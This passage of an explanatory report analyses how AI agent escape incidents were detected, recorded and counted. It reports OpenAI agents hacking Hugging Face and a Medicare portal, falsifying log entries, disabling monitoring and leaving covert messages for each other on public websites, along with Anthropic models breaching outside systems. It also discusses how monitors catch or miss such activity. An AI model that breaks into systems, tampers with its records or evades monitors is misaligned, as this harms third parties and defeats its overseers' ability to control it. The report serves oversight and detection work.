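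IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. They believed an agent was looking for the test's materials and solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning of hundreds of agents, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's log was good evidence of what had happened to its systems, but poor evidence of how many agents were involved and what they wanted. Agents' reasoning isn't conclusive either, as Anthropic's change of mind about its own models shows.

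Several important matters remained uncertain:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified to show something other than what had happened. Those that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. They also saw no case in which an agent had successfully deleted earlier entries, but couldn't exclude it.
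- The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times.
- Some agents had communicated through other channels. The investigators think these carried only a small part of the traffic.
- The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't replay its decisions as Anthropic did with its own models.

The falsified entries show that even a harness log can be unreliable if the agent can interfere with the software that runs and records its tool calls. This is another reason to keep a second record out of the agent's reach.

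Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also based on Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They still think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

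They had also agreed with OpenAI to leave out some matters, including how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The account therefore describes the agents in detail but includes very little about the monitoring that should have stopped them. That may change, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and that METR will assess its monitoring as well as the alignment of its models.

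### Months of logs and three different counts

OpenAI's agents had also reached systems outside Hugging Face. On 18 June, they accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its agents' past activity, and gave notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. For the affected organisation, the delay before notice matters as much as the delay before discovery, because it can't secure its systems or warn anyone until it knows about the intrusion.

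The review has taken months. In late September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been slower than the company would have liked and that staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. OpenAI now had to find the harmful acts in logs too large for any team to read, which was harder than recording the activity.

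Estimates of the number of incidents differ enormously, mostly because people are counting different things. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, puts the number under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers in the tens of thousands. The count covers any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Some cases come from tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most aren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

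A count like that depends heavily on how many tests a company runs. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests that were impossible to solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, and a company could halve the number by running half as many tests.

The other two figures come from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint claims that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The article notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI replied, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over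 Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the two figures are right, about two-thirds of the cases OpenAI had recognised were missing from the public record.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. A log of sent messages would not show this, because the agent sent none. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two further cases in which OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring or safety alerts during ordinary programming work. An absence of alerts is therefore reassuring only if a separate check confirms that the monitor is still running.

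### An incident contained within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much more quickly. While it was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model's activity extended beyond the test environment. The institute's monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

Mythos 5 was also responsible for one of the breaches that Anthropic found only by searching old transcripts, so the model can't explain the difference. The institute, however, was watching while the test ran, and it was watching the network, where the evidence doesn't depend on what a model writes about its situation. Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation could mislead a monitor that read its reasoning, but a network monitor could still see the traffic leaving the building. The institute's staff also intervened in response to the alert,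 whereas OpenAI's staff had let their evaluation continue in June.

Outgoing traffic is an especially useful signal in a test environment, because a test usually needs few outside connections, so an unexpected one stands out. It would be much less useful for monitoring the refund agent, whose ordinary work consists of requests to outside services.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows that a quick alert isn't enough. California's complaint alleges that the company detected an agent's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot within minutes, but that nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. By then OpenAI had tightened its security in response to the Hugging Face attack. Stopping a large training run by mistake is expensive, so a company may want a person to decide. A cheaper compromise would be to suspend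 only the agent that triggered the alert, or cut its network access, while a person reads the trace.

Even one hour can be too long. In one of the Anthropic cases, something the model had published was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time.

### What outsiders found

Some of the evidence was on public websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* summarises a Reuters report in which six independent investigators identified ten websites that OpenAI's agents had used to leave messages for one another, in addition to an already known German wiki. The activity was closer to spam, and the agents hadn't hacked the sites. One site belonged to a high-school chemistry teacher, and others were the personal pages of Polish technology workers.

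OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of their severity and their effect on others, and was also examining spam-like activity. That order is sensible for a company with too many logs to read, but it leaves less serious cases waiting, and outsiders publicised some of these first. The investigators could identify the sites from public pages without OpenAI's permission or logs. They would have needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct the runs, including how many agents read a message and what those agents did next.

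*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) had examined to what extent outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control. It drew on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). The paper lists 12 kinds of trace and rates each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Two score highly on both: conversations that users publish because an AI system behaved badly, and output that goes far beyond what a task requires.

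Traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models is the trace that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees trusted most. An agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. But the companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders would need an agreement to see it. Unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers are also valuable evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues rate them as hard to monitor without a regulator's access. The UK institute noticed such connections within an hour because it could watch its own network.

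Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outside methods can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and should complement monitoring from inside. The websites support that view. The investigators succeeded by using messages that agents left for each other on public pages, which have no separate entry in the paper's list of 12 traces. This is a minor weakness, because the paper describes its framework as exploratory.

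The paper, dated 23 June 2026, also states that nobody had validated the framework on real incidents, because none had been confirmed. Anthropic's models had already breached outside systems in January and April, and OpenAI's agents had accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June. The statement may refer to a more extreme kind of event, but it was a fair summary of what the public knew at the time.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

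The share of known cases that monitoring caught is not a meaningful measure of how well monitoring works, because a case has to be discovered before anyone can count it. If people had found ten serious incidents, the list would be the same length whether agents had caused ten or a thousand.

The refund company can't use Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs to estimate how often its own agent will cause harm. The runs were security tests in which the developer had told the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Three cases in that many runs is about one in 47,000, but BTW Media warns that such a figure would be falsely precise, since the runs differed in model, test, configuration and date. The search had also missed a case.

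The discovery delays are misleading too. As of November 2026, the list can include a September incident only if someone discovered it within two months. A September incident that takes seven months to discover, as Anthropic's January case did, isn't on the list yet. Recent cases will therefore tend to have short delays even if monitoring hasn't improved.

In principle, two independent searches could be used to estimate how many incidents have been missed. If the first finds *a* incidents, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *ab/m*. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Suppose one team finds eight incidents, another finds six, and three are the same. The second team found three of the first team's eight, which suggests that its six incidents are about three-eighths of the total, so there are probably about 16.

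The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 for Anthropic's two searches, which would mean that nothing is missing. But it assumes that the searches are independent, and Anthropic carried out both and knew the answers before the second one. If both searches overlook the same kind of case, their results will match and the formula will underestimate the total. METR's investigation could provide a better comparison, since its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. For that comparison, METR would have to choose its own search method and apply it without relying on Anthropic's list.

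The known cases also weren't discovered independently. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, which led OpenAI to examine its agents' activity. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and preparations for METR's review of that search uncovered the January case. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as the two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed theirs, several cases in this table might still be unknown.

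| Case | Was it recorded? | Who noticed first? | How long did it take? | What did the record allow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Yes, in stored transcripts | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Notice to victims, replays of the models' decisions and tests of monitors |
| Anthropic's January breach | Yes, in stored transcripts | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Notice to the victim and a first assessment of the model's behaviour |
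| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, by both companies | Hugging Face, although OpenAI had an earlier alert about the message board | Five days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | A reconstruction of about 1,200 agents, with gaps and some falsified entries |
| Medicare portal | Yes, judging by its later discovery | Nobody until August | At least six weeks, and 84 days until notice | Late notice |
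| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, in network traffic | The institute's own monitoring | Contained within an hour | Intervention while the incident was under way |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September (alleged) | Yes | OpenAI's own monitoring | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop | A stop by human reviewers |
| Messages on ten public websites | Yes, on the sites themselves | Independent investigators | Unclear | Identification of the sites, but not a full account of the runs |
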